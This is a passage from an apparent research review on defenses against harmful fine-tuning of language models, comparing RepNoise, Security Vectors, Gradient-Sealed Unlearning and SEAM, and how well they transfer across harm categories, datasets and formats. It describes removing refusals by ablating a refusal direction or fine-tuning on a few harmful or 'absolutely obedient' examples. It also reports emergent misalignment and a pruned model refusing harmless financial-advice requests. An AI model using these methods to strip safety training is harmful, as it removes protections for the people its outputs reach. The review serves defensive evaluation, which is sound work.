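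For an unseen harm such as malware, the argument depends on how the defended model responds to the new prompts before the attack. If it has learned to respond to anything that sounds harmful with irrelevant prose, an attack with malware data has to suppress that prose, which should damage the model. If it still gives a plain refusal to malware questions, or answers them, the attack suppresses nothing of general value. An evaluator can easily check this by asking the defended model questions from the missing category and seeing whether the answers are irrelevant.

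### Gradient-Sealed Unlearning: closing the gates that learning uses

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), which is meant to stop a model from acquiring knowledge in a forbidden domain. GSU is based on the observation that suppressing a model's answers does not control what the model can learn next, because two models that give identical answers can respond very differently to the same training step.

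Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise for one step. Let $F(\theta)$ be a smooth score of the model's ability in the forbidden domain, and let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's training loss, so that one step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of directions in weight space that affect the forbidden ability, and let $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\, g$ be the part of $g$ that lies in $\mathcal{S}$. Then

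$$\Delta F = -\eta\, \langle \nabla F(\theta), g \rangle + O(\eta^2)\ \le\ \eta\, L_F\, \|\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\, g\| + O(\eta^2),$$

where $L_F$ limits how steeply $F$ can change. The equality is a first-order expansion. The inequality follows because $\nabla F$ lies entirely in $\mathcal{S}$, so only the part of $g$ in $\mathcal{S}$ can contribute. If a defender makes that part small, a single step cannot teach the model much about the forbidden domain.

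Li and colleagues call the assumption that $\nabla F$ lies entirely in $\mathcal{S}$ an idealized condition of local separation. Under this condition, the weights' possible movements can be split into those that affect the forbidden ability and those that, to first order, do not. Real networks are unlikely to separate so cleanly, since hazardous biology draws on a great deal of ordinary biology. The bound also covers only one small step, while an attack takes hundreds, and a large $\|\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\, g\|$ permits fast learning but does not guarantee it.

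The score $F$ and the directions $\mathcal{S}$ belong to one domain. A second domain has its own score $F'$, directions $\mathcal{S}'$ and attack gradient $g'$, so defending it requires keeping $\|\Pi_{\mathcal{S}'}\, g'\|$ small. A defense built on the first domain reduces this norm only to the extent that the two domains use the same pathways.

GSU looks for these pathways in the gates of the network. In the Llama and Qwen models that Li and colleagues used, each channel in certain layers has a gate that computes a number $u = w \cdot h$ from the layer's input $h$ and passes it through a function $\phi$ called SiLU. The gradient that reaches the gate's weights $w$ is $c\, \phi'(u)\, h$, where $c$ collects the influence of the rest of the network. The derivative $\phi'(u)$ is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about 0.03 in size at $u = -5$ and almost nothing at $u = -10$. A gate with a strongly negative $u$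 therefore hardly learns. GSU exploits this in three stages:

1. Expose: fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a proxy dataset $D_f$ from the forbidden domain. This dataset is GSU's construction data.
2. Localize: compare the copy with the original on the same text, and select the gates whose $u$ rose most, first choosing layers and then channels within them. Discard the copy.
3. Seal: starting again from the original weights, train the model to keep $u$ below a negative threshold $\tau$ at the selected gates.

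The loss in the third stage is

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{L_{\text{sup}}(\theta; D_f)}_{\text{forbidden data}} + \lambda_s \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, u(\theta) - \tau)^2\big]}_{\text{forbidden data, selected gates}} + \lambda_r\, L_{\text{ret}}(\theta; D_{\text{benign}}).$$

$L_{\text{sup}}$ suppresses the forbidden answers in the released model, the middle term is the seal, and $L_{\text{ret}}$ preserves normal performance. The loss is closest to template T2 because it acts on the activations that forbidden text produces. The simulated attack only helps choose the gates and does not appear in the loss.

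The seal works on an unseen harm only if learning that harm uses the same gates and its text keeps those gates in the negative range. A gate's $u$ depends on the input $h$, so a gate that stays shut for text about pathogens can be open for text about web servers, and while it is open it learns normally. Li and colleagues do not claim more than this, and their formal setup draws the defender's proxy data and the attacker's data from the same distribution.

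They did measure both conditions for new facts within one domain. They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors, all unknown to the model, and gave the defender 4 facts about each and the attacker 8 others. The channels that changed most when the model learned the defender's facts also tended to change most when it learned the attacker's (rank correlation 0.617). Blocking updates to the top 10% of these channels reduced the attacker's gain by about 24%. The proxy data therefore helped find channels that contributed to the attacker's learning, but about three quarters of that learning still happened, even though both sets of facts were about the same people.

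A related experiment on the same dataset measured the seal itself. GSU cut the average size of $\phi'(u)$ at the selected gates by about 24% on the defender's facts, 23% on the attacker's facts and 11% on the data whose performance it was supposed to preserve. Nearly all of the effect carried over to new facts about the same authors, and almost half of it reached text that the defense did not target. The reduction for a different domain could fall anywhere around these values. An evaluator who has the weights from before and after the defense can run the same comparison on text from a held-out category before running any attack. If $\phi'(u)$ has barely changed on that text, the seal gives little protection against that harm.

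## What different harms share inside a model

These defenses can protect against an unseen harm only if learning it relies on parts of the model that the construction data also involved. There is good evidence that different harms share such parts. To answer a question about either malware or poison, a model has to stop refusing, and it seems to use much the same internal mechanisms in both cases. But each harm also has its own content, which fine-tuning may be able to teach even when a defense blocks everything the harms have in common.

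### Evidence for shared structure

The simplest account comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction $r$. They then removed the part of every activation $x$ that lies along it,

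$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\, \hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. With this change at every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. If one direction controls refusal for many harms, fine-tuning needs to weaken only one signal, which would explain how ten examples could unlock 11 categories for Qi and colleagues.

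The refusal direction concerns whether a model answers, not how it produces the answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that produce harmful answers once refusal is out of the way. They scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

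Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps produce the answer. Orgad and colleagues spared the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the other top-ranked weights to zero. These made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even when the researchers disabled refusal and wrote the compliant opening of the answer themselves. The models kept most of their general abilities but became more cautious, refusing some harmless requests for financial advice.

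The same study tested transfer between harms by changing weights selected using one category and measuring the effect on another. It excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Changing the weights selected from malware answers also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and results were similar for almost all other pairs of categories. In Qwen2.5-14B, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while the weights for harmful answers had almost no overlap with those for answering trivia questions.

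How much different harms share inside a model may depend on its safety training. Orgad and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training stages. Up to supervised fine-tuning, removing the harmful weights had little effect beyond making the model refuse. They could impair harmful answers without relying on refusal only after preference training, which teaches a model to favor good answers over bad ones. A transfer result on one model may therefore not hold for another with different safety training.

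Rosati and colleagues used each model's activations on 15,000 BeaverTails examples, half of them unsafe, to train and test classifiers that recognize harmful inputs. The classifiers were no more accurate after an attack than before, which supports a related claim that harmful fine-tuning draws on what a model already contains. RepNoise lowered the classifiers' accuracy, and a later attack did not restore it.

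This result is limited evidence for transfer. The classifiers distinguished only safe from unsafe, so they would work equally well whether the model had one general representation of harm or 14 separate ones. They also couldn't detect whether an attack had trained new facts into the model, since a model can represent a question about nerve agents as harmful without being able to answer it.

Emergent misalignment is another reason to expect harms to share structure. In this phenomenon, named by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful behavior makes it misbehave on general, harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues studied it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Before fine-tuning, they zeroed a small set of weights they had linked to the misbehavior. The misbehavior then spread much less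 to other subjects. This was usually true even when they had identified the weights using one kind of advice and fine-tuned the model on another.

But with the shared weights removed, training on bad medical advice still taught the model to give bad medical advice, although it had less effect on other subjects. The spread of misbehavior therefore shows that harms share weights, but removing those weights may not stop a model from learning each harm. This favors attackers, who need only one way of teaching the harm that the defender failed to block. Removing the weights for harmful answers also did not reduce emergent misalignment, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to depend on different weights.

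### Several directions, and differences between categories

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions with three properties: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves harmless answers unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. The edges of each cone are perpendicular vectors, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal.

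Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that were independent in a stricter sense, because removing one barely changed how strongly the others appeared in the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together led to more harmful answers than removing the original refusal direction. They tested every direction on a mixture of harms, so the results don't show that each harm has its own direction. The results do suggest that a defense could preserve one refusal mechanism while an attack weakens another, even within a single category.

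Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did separate the categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed a refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, using 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 harmless ones. The table gives some of the cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B. The columns are four groups from SorryBench, a collection of requests that models should decline, and the last three rows come from other datasets.

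| | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe requests (CoCoNot) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
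| Incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Directions computed from different samples of the same SorryBench group had average cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, so the differences between groups are not sampling noise. These differences are modest compared with the groups' distance from incomplete requests, which a model declines because information is missing. The choice of dataset can matter more than the harm category. Each SorryBench group was closer to the other three than to the harmful requests from WildGuardMix, but the unsafe requests from CoCoNot were close to all four.

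Joad and colleagues then removed each direction and counted how many refusals turned into answers on a broad set of prompts. Removing the hate-speech direction turned 6.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen-7B, 19.1% in Llama-3-8B and 0.4% in Gemma. Removing directions built from a mixture of groups had a much larger effect. The best mixture for each model turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, while simple mixtures of 33 prompts averaged 35% to 46%.

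These low numbers lack a matched control, so they may not reflect poor transfer. For Gemma, 0.4% is about one prompt out of 227. If hate speech made up a fair share of those prompts, removing its direction failed even on hate speech, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the effect would transfer to other harms. Adding directions gave more uniform results. At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, and the refusals differed mainly in wording.

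Some of the variation between categories may lie in how models represent harm rather than how they refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. They read the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the instruction.

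To separate the two, they followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal representation of those instructions as harmful. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together to make safety training more robust.

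The summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. It suggests that the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread across categories because the fine-tuning acts mostly on the shared refusal signal. If so, a defense that protects refusal should transfer further than one that alters how the model represents particular harmful subjects. RepNoise alters those representations, so it may depend more on which subjects its construction data covers.

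### Categories that predict one another

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested whether a model's answers in one category predict how easily prompts can make it misbehave in another. They gave 2,622 prompts in 11 harmful categories and one harmless category to 82 models from 24 providers. For each category, they converted the answers into vectors and placed models with similar answers close together on a map. For the 79 models with complete data, they then used the five nearest models on that map to predict how often each model would comply in every other category.

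Every category gave better predictions than guessing the average for all models. Adult content was the best predictor and cybercrime the worst. Even harmless prompts did about as well as the median harmful category, so Helm and colleagues concluded that the map captures how models respond to requests in general, not a weakness in particular categories.

The study concerns prompts, not fine-tuning, and it compares different models. A company that trains its model carefully against adult content probably also trains it carefully against cybercrime. Weakness in the two categories would then be correlated across models even if the two had nothing in common inside any one model. It would therefore be a mistake to choose adult content as construction data just because it best predicts weakness in the other categories.

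Helm and colleagues measured the distance between harmful categories in two ways, by the meaning of the prompts and by the maps of model behavior. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.649. Categories with similar text therefore tend to produce similar patterns of behavior, so comparing prompts gives an easy first estimate of how different two categories are. But the correlation is too weak for text alone to establish whether a held-out category is distant.

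### Measuring the distance between categories

An evaluator with access to the weights has better options, and gradients are a sensible place to start because a defense is meant to affect learning. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the average fine-tuning gradients on two categories, computed on the undefended model. Their cosine shows whether the first step of training on one category would also reduce the loss on the other. None of the studies above reports this cosine for pairs of harm categories, though computing it requires only one gradient per dataset.

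A high cosine can be misleading, because both gradients may contain the same push from refusal to compliance. Suppose that $g_A = s + a$ and $g_B = s + b$, where $s$ is this shared push, $a$ and $b$ are specific to each category, and all three are perpendicular. Then

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\sqrt{(\|s\|^2 + \|a\|^2)(\|s\|^2 + \|b\|^2)}}.$$

If all three parts have equal length, the cosine is 0.5. As the attack removes the model's refusals, $s$ shrinks and the cosine falls toward zero, even though the attacker is still teaching the model $b$. Two categories can therefore look similar at the start of an attack and very different a few hundred steps later.

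One remedy is to compute the gradient separately for the first few tokens of each answer, where the model begins to comply or refuse, and for the rest, which contains most of the content. If the categories' gradients have a high cosine similarity only on the opening tokens, the categories share little beyond compliance. The evaluator also needs two reference values. The cosine between random halves of one category shows the effect of noise, and the cosine between a harmful category and harmless questions and answers in the same format shows how much of the similarity comes from the format.

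Activation overlap, such as the cosines in the table above, is easier to compute because it needs only prompts, but it measures how the model represents a request, not what fine-tuning would change. The method can also create similarity, because Joad and colleagues subtracted averages computed on the same pool of harmless prompts for every group in the table. If the averages for two harmful groups and the harmless pool differed by equal amounts from a common center, in three perpendicular directions, the two refusal directions would have a cosine of 0.5 even though the harmful groups had nothing specific in common.

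Similar directions can also have different effects. The hate-speech and crime directions in Gemma have a cosine of 0.92, but removing the crime direction changed 14.1% of refusals, while removing the hate-speech direction changed only 0.4%. Nor does a low cosine guarantee that two mechanisms are independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

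Cross-category fine-tuning measures behavior directly. The evaluator trains one copy of the undefended model on category $A$ and another on category $B$, then tests both on $B$. A simple measure of spread is

$$\text{spread}(A \to B) = \frac{H_B(\text{after } A) - H_B(\text{before})}{H_B(\text{after } B) - H_B(\text{before})},$$

where $H_B$ is the harmfulness score on questions from $B$. For example, if violent-crime training raises the malware score from 0.05 to 0.60 and malware training raises it to 0.70, the spread is 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85. Spread needn't be symmetric, so the evaluator should measure it in both directions.

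This test takes more resources and can miss differences between categories. A few harmful examples can remove refusals in general, so a long attack may give a spread close to 1 for every pair. Short attacks of several lengths are more informative because they show how quickly each category affects the others. High spread also does not guarantee that a defense will transfer, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. Even if training on violent crime makes the model answer malware questions, training on malware may still work through a different mechanism.

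Low spread and a low gradient cosine on the later parts of answers are, together, better evidence that a held-out category is distant. For malware, the evaluator should also check whether the answers contain working code. Otherwise, a model that is now willing to answer but can't write the code may look as if it has learned the new category.

### What this predicts for the two kinds of attack

Because harm categories share structure inside a model, defenses against refusal removal should transfer substantially between them, especially when the categories come from the same dataset. A defense that keeps a model refusing violent-crime questions under attack probably also protects some of what makes it refuse malware questions. Consistent with this, RepNoise resists attacks that use BeaverTails categories withheld from its construction data. Transfer should still be incomplete, because models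 have several refusal mechanisms and the construction data may not involve all of them equally. Transfer should also be weaker when the new dataset differs in style as well as subject.

There is much less reason to expect transfer for knowledge acquisition. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge with the pruning method that had worked for harmful answers, but they could not separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples also largely restored their harmful answers, although some imitated the form of harmful content without usable substance. Blocking the shared machinery may therefore delay an attacker, but it does not remove the knowledge behind harmful answers or prevent the model from learning more.

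Many real attacks both weaken a model's refusals and teach it something new. A malware dataset, for example, can make a model willing to write code it already knows how to write, and also teach it techniques it has never encountered. An evaluator can separate these effects by running two attacks within the held-out category, one using tasks that the original model can do but refuses, and the other using facts it does not know. If a defense transfers because different harms share refusal mechanisms, it should resist the attack on refused tasks much better than the attack that teaches new facts.

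## Experiments that hold out categories, datasets and formats

If a model refuses different kinds of harm through the same mechanism, a defense built without one category should still hold when an attacker trains on that category. Rosati and colleagues tested this with RepNoise, a defense that turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise, and found that the defense held almost completely. But when they used attack data from another dataset, or changed the task from answering questions to continuing toxic text, most of the protection disappeared.

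### Withholding five categories of BeaverTails

Rosati and colleagues removed five categories of harm from the BeaverTails construction data and used the rest to defend Llama-2-7B-chat. They then fine-tuned the defended model and an undefended copy on 1,000 examples from a withheld category, at three learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so within this range a higher rate generally makes a stronger attack. A classifier rated the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored 0.05 before any attack.

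| Attack data | Undefended at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | RepNoise at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | Undefended at $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | RepNoise at $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | Undefended at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | RepNoise at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Toxic | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
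| Violence | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Random half | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

After the attack, the undefended model scored 0.40 to 0.81 on the withheld categories, and the defended model scored 0.00 to 0.14. For the control in the last row, the researchers built the defense from 5,000 random BeaverTails examples and attacked with 5,000 others, so both sets covered the same categories. The defended scores there, 0.08 to 0.12, are about the same as those for the withheld categories.

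This control is inexact because the attack used five times as many examples. Oddly, the undefended model reached only 0.35 after 5,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, although elsewhere in the same study it reached 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.74 after 10,000.

The results for withheld categories can also be compared with the study's main results, where the attack used 1,000 examples from BeaverTails as a whole and the construction data included those same examples. In the main results, RepNoise lowered the harmfulness score by 0.39, 0.63 and 0.63 at the three learning rates. On the withheld categories, the average reductions were 0.43, 0.69 and 0.66. Because the two attacks used different data, these figures do not give a proper transfer ratio, but they show no sign that withholding a category weakened the defense.

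RepNoise also did not get this result by making the model unable to learn. Rosati and colleagues took a RepNoise model built with no categories held out and fine-tuned it on five harmless tasks that turn text into structured data. It learned them about as well as the undefended model did. On descriptions of video games, for example, both models' scores for word overlap with the correct output rose from about 0.2 to 0.83.

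The scores for sexually explicit content need more caution, because 0.00 is lower than the model's score before any attack. When the researchers tried a wider range of learning rates with ordinary BeaverTails attacks, they marked every score of 0.00 as coming from disfluent output. The zeros in the table are not marked this way, but the model may still have stopped writing coherent text rather than continued to refuse.

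The researchers also don't say explicitly whether they withheld all five categories at once or one at a time. They write of "withholding five categories of harm" and then attacking with examples "from that subset", which suggests that they built the defense from the other nine categories and attacked the same defended model five times. Withholding one category at a time would have made the test considerably easier, because the defense tested against violence data, for example, would have been built with data on crime and toxic language.

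### Why a withheld category is a mild test

Even if all five categories were missing, the defender and the attacker still drew on the same pool of 18,106 examples, whose harmful answers all came from Alpaca-7B. RepNoise also needs safe answers, and these all came from Llama-2-7B-chat.

The categories are broad and overlap. The full name of the violence label is "violence, aiding and abetting, incitement", and in a case study by Yi and colleagues, the moderation model released with BeaverTails gave this label to answers about the best place to drive over the speed limit. An attack with "violence" data may therefore include a fair amount of advice on petty lawbreaking, which is close to what remains in the construction data under unethical behavior. BeaverTails has no "toxic" category, so the "toxic" row presumably covers its label for hate speech and offensive language, which overlaps with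 discrimination.

The classifier that scored the answers was also trained on BeaverTails, and the researchers do not say whether the test questions came from the withheld category or from the whole dataset. If the questions came from the whole dataset, the scores show whether training on crime made the model harmful in general, but they are weaker evidence of whether it learned to help with crime. The results also come from a single random seed, and RepNoise is very sensitive to the seed.

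The result still shows that RepNoise did more than teach the model to resist particular questions, because a defense that did only that would have failed the test. But the test can't show whether RepNoise defends against harmful answers in general or only against those from BeaverTails.

### From BeaverTails to HEx-PHI

To test RepNoise on data from another source, Rosati and colleagues attacked with the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. The dataset contains no answers, so they generated refusals with the original Llama-2-7B-chat and harmful answers with a copy they had made harmful by training it on BeaverTails. They checked both sets by hand. The attack trained on 100 of the instructions for 25 passes, or about 50 steps.

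| Construction data | Attack data | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 100 BeaverTails examples | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | 100 HEx-PHI examples | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails, extended with 230 other HEx-PHI examples | 100 HEx-PHI examples | 0.01 |

RepNoise fails fairly clearly against the HEx-PHI attack when the defender has no HEx-PHI data. The first row suggests that it stops the BeaverTails attack, and the last row suggests that it works against HEx-PHI once the defender has some HEx-PHI data, but both rows are weaker evidence than they seem.

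The first row is meant as a matched control, but the researchers give no score for an undefended model under the same attack. Elsewhere they report that an attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, using settings from Qi and colleagues, raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. The settings of the two attacks may have differed, but if they were similar, the model would have scored 0.06 without any defense, and the row shows only that the attack was weak.

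The result in the last row depends on a defense with an unusually high learning rate, 15 times the one used for BeaverTails. The score of 0.01 is again lower than the model's normal score before any attack, which could mean that the extended defense had damaged the model. A check on harmless tasks, like the one for ordinary RepNoise, would show whether it had. It is also unclear whether the test questions were new or were the 100 used in the attack, whose answers the model could have memorized over 25 passes.

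The missing undefended score rules out an exact transfer ratio, but it is possible to put a limit on it. Let $x$ be the score of an undefended model after the HEx-PHI attack. Then

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{x - 0.74}{x - 0.01}.$$

Undefended Llama-2-7B-chat scored at most 0.81 anywhere in the study. If $x$ was 0.81, the ratio is 0.07 / 0.80, or about 0.09. If $x$ was 0.74, the ratio is zero, and if it was lower, the ratio is negative. The BeaverTails defense was therefore less than a tenth as effective against HEx-PHI as the extended one, and may have had no effect.

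### Source or category?

HEx-PHI comes from a different source than BeaverTails, but most of its 11 categories have a close counterpart there, including hate speech, physical harm, adult content, fraud and privacy violation. Malware and tailored financial advice have no counterpart, and political campaigning has only a loose one. These three categories make up 90 of HEx-PHI's 330 instructions, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 27 instructions from them.

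RepNoise did better on five BeaverTails categories missing from its construction data than on the HEx-PHI instructions, which were new questions on largely familiar subjects. It scored at most 0.14 on the missing categories, even though those attacks used ten times as many examples, and 0.74 on HEx-PHI (lower is better). Source and wording are therefore a more likely explanation for the gap than category. BeaverTails questions are often short and casual, such as "Have any tips on how to pick pocket someone?", while the HEx-PHI instructions come from several sources and are formatted differently.

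However, the 27 examples from unfamiliar categories might have been enough to remove the model's refusals in the other categories too, even though they were a minority of the attack data. Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples. Two further attacks would help to decide between the explanations, one using only the HEx-PHI categories that BeaverTails also covers and the other using only those it lacks. If the first attack succeeded, unfamiliar categories could not explain its success.

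The source of the harmful answers might also have mattered. A close relative of the model under attack wrote the HEx-PHI answers, and a model usually finds such text easier to predict than text from an unrelated model. These answers may therefore have been easier to relearn than those of Alpaca-7B, whatever their subject. But the model that wrote them had itself been trained on BeaverTails answers, so their style was probably not very different from that of the construction data. If RepNoise failed because of a difference in style, a fairly small difference was enough.

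Malware raises a separate problem, because RepNoise seems to depend on the model already refusing harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues also applied it to the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training. It lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack, but an attack with 10,000 BeaverTails examples at the lowest learning rate raised the score to 0.63. RepNoise might therefore do little about malware if the model does not already refuse to write malicious code, even if the construction data includes malware.

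### From answering questions to continuing toxic text

Rosati and colleagues made the largest shift in their study by changing the task itself. They used 351 examples that the DecodingTrust benchmark selected from RealToxicityPrompts. In these examples, the model has to continue a toxic passage. They built one defense from these examples and another from BeaverTails, and attacked each with both kinds of data. They also attacked an undefended model, so we can calculate a proper transfer ratio from their results.

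| Attack data | Learning rate | No defense | Matched defense | Mismatched defense | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails questions and answers | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.24 |
| | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Toxic continuations | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.63 | −0.58 |
| | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
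| | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The first three rows show a defense built on toxic continuations and attacked with BeaverTails. Against the weakest attack, which used the lowest learning rate, it did slightly better than the matched defense. The exact ratio of 1.24 means little, because the study's main results give the matched defense a score of 0.08 at this learning rate instead of 0.13, which would make the ratio 1.08. The attack had almost no effect in either case. But doubling the learning rate cut the ratio to 0.48, and a further increase cut it to 0.16. The toxic-continuation defense therefore only slightly raised the strength an attacker needs. An evaluator who tested only the lowest learning rate would conclude that the defense transfers perfectly.

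In the other direction, there was almost no transfer. The BeaverTails defense prevented at most 13% of the harm that the matched defense prevented. At the lowest learning rate, the model with this defense ended up more toxic than the undefended model (0.63 against 0.40), although it had been less toxic before the attack (0.15 against 0.24). With one seed, it is hard to say whether RepNoise made the model easier to train toward toxic text or this was an unlucky run.

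The researchers trained the toxic-continuation defense for four passes instead of one and made one of the weights in its loss function 4,000 times larger. These settings may have made it a stronger intervention, which could explain why 351 examples of abusive text gave some protection against harmful answers while 10,000 harmful questions and answers gave almost none against abusive text. The two halves of the table also use different scoring tools, so ratios are safer to compare within each half than between them.

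The toxic category gives the best comparison between a missing category and a new format. In the category test, Rosati and colleagues removed toxic language from the construction data and attacked with toxic questions and answers, a format the data still included. The defended model scored between 0.06 and 0.12. In the format test, they left hate speech and offensive language in the data but attacked with toxic continuations, a format the data lacked, and the model scored between 0.63 and 0.68. The defense therefore did well against the missing category but badly against the new format. They advise defenders to collect samples comprehensively from every domain they want to protect.

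These results are not encouraging for the defense built on crime and privacy data if it faces a malware attack. Malware data would come from a new dataset as well as a new category, and it would often be code instead of prose. Judging by the results for RepNoise, the new dataset and the switch to code would each probably be a bigger obstacle than the new category.

### Security Vectors: few examples, one source

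Zhou and colleagues tested Security Vectors, the defense that keeps a harmful adapter switched on during fine-tuning, by attacking Llama-2-7B-chat with 10, 100 or 1,000 examples. These came from the same collection as the 100 examples used to train the adapter, but included none of them. GPT-3.5 rated the model's answers to three sets of harmful questions from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings.

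| Attack data | Undefended | Security Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | – |
| 10 harmful examples | 2.71 | 1.03 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.73 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 4.09 | 1.06 |
| 10 obedience examples | 4.12 | 1.02 |

After an attack with 1,000 examples, the undefended model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 55% of the questions and the defended one to none. A hundred construction examples were enough to block an attack with ten times as many, so the adapter does not need to have seen the attacker's exact data. The result doesn't show transfer between categories, because the researchers withheld none from the construction data. Some of the questions used to measure damage after the attack came from other collections, including one on hate speech, but the attacker's training data came from the same source as the defender's.

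The last row comes closer to a test of transfer. Its ten examples contain nothing harmful and train the model to be "absolutely obedient", as in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. The adapter was not trained on anything like them, yet it blocked their harmful effect entirely. This fits the idea that an adapter trained on some harms makes the model compliant in general. The defended model still adopted the new identity. When asked how to start shoplifting, it called itself an absolutely obedient agent but refused to help.

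RepNoise held up much less well when Rosati and colleagues tried the same kind of obedience attack on it, with GPT-4 as the judge. The undefended model's score rose from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4, so RepNoise prevented only about a quarter of the increase. After training on Alpaca, the ordinary instruction-following dataset, the defended model scored slightly worse than the undefended one, 2.13 against 1.68. The researchers describe RepNoise as defending against both attacks, but by their own scores this overstates its effect on the first attack and is wrong about the second.

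Security Vectors protected less well when the attack's learning rate was five times the rate used to train its adapter, although a new adapter trained at the higher rate restored protection. It also did less well when Rosati and colleagues trained an adapter on 10,000 BeaverTails examples and attacked with the same data. The defended model scored 0.07 after 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate but 0.52 at the highest, and 0.66 at the highest rate with 10,000 examples. This was not quite the original method, because they left out the step that adapts the adapter to moving weights after failing to find enough detail to reproduce it. This version of the defense fails at the highest learning rate even on the examples it was built from, so a held-out attack at that rate would not test transfer.

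### SEAM on seven unseen categories

The clearest later test concerns SEAM, a self-destruction defense that makes harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. Wang and colleagues built it from the first seven BeaverTails categories, withheld the other seven all at once, and attacked only with those. If the split follows the dataset's alphabetical list, the first seven run from animal abuse to hate speech, and the attack categories include privacy violation, self-harm, terrorism and violence.

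The table compares this attack with their standard one, in which the construction and attack data are different examples drawn from all of BeaverTails. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. It was 50.9 before the attack, and the fully collapsed models scored about 25.

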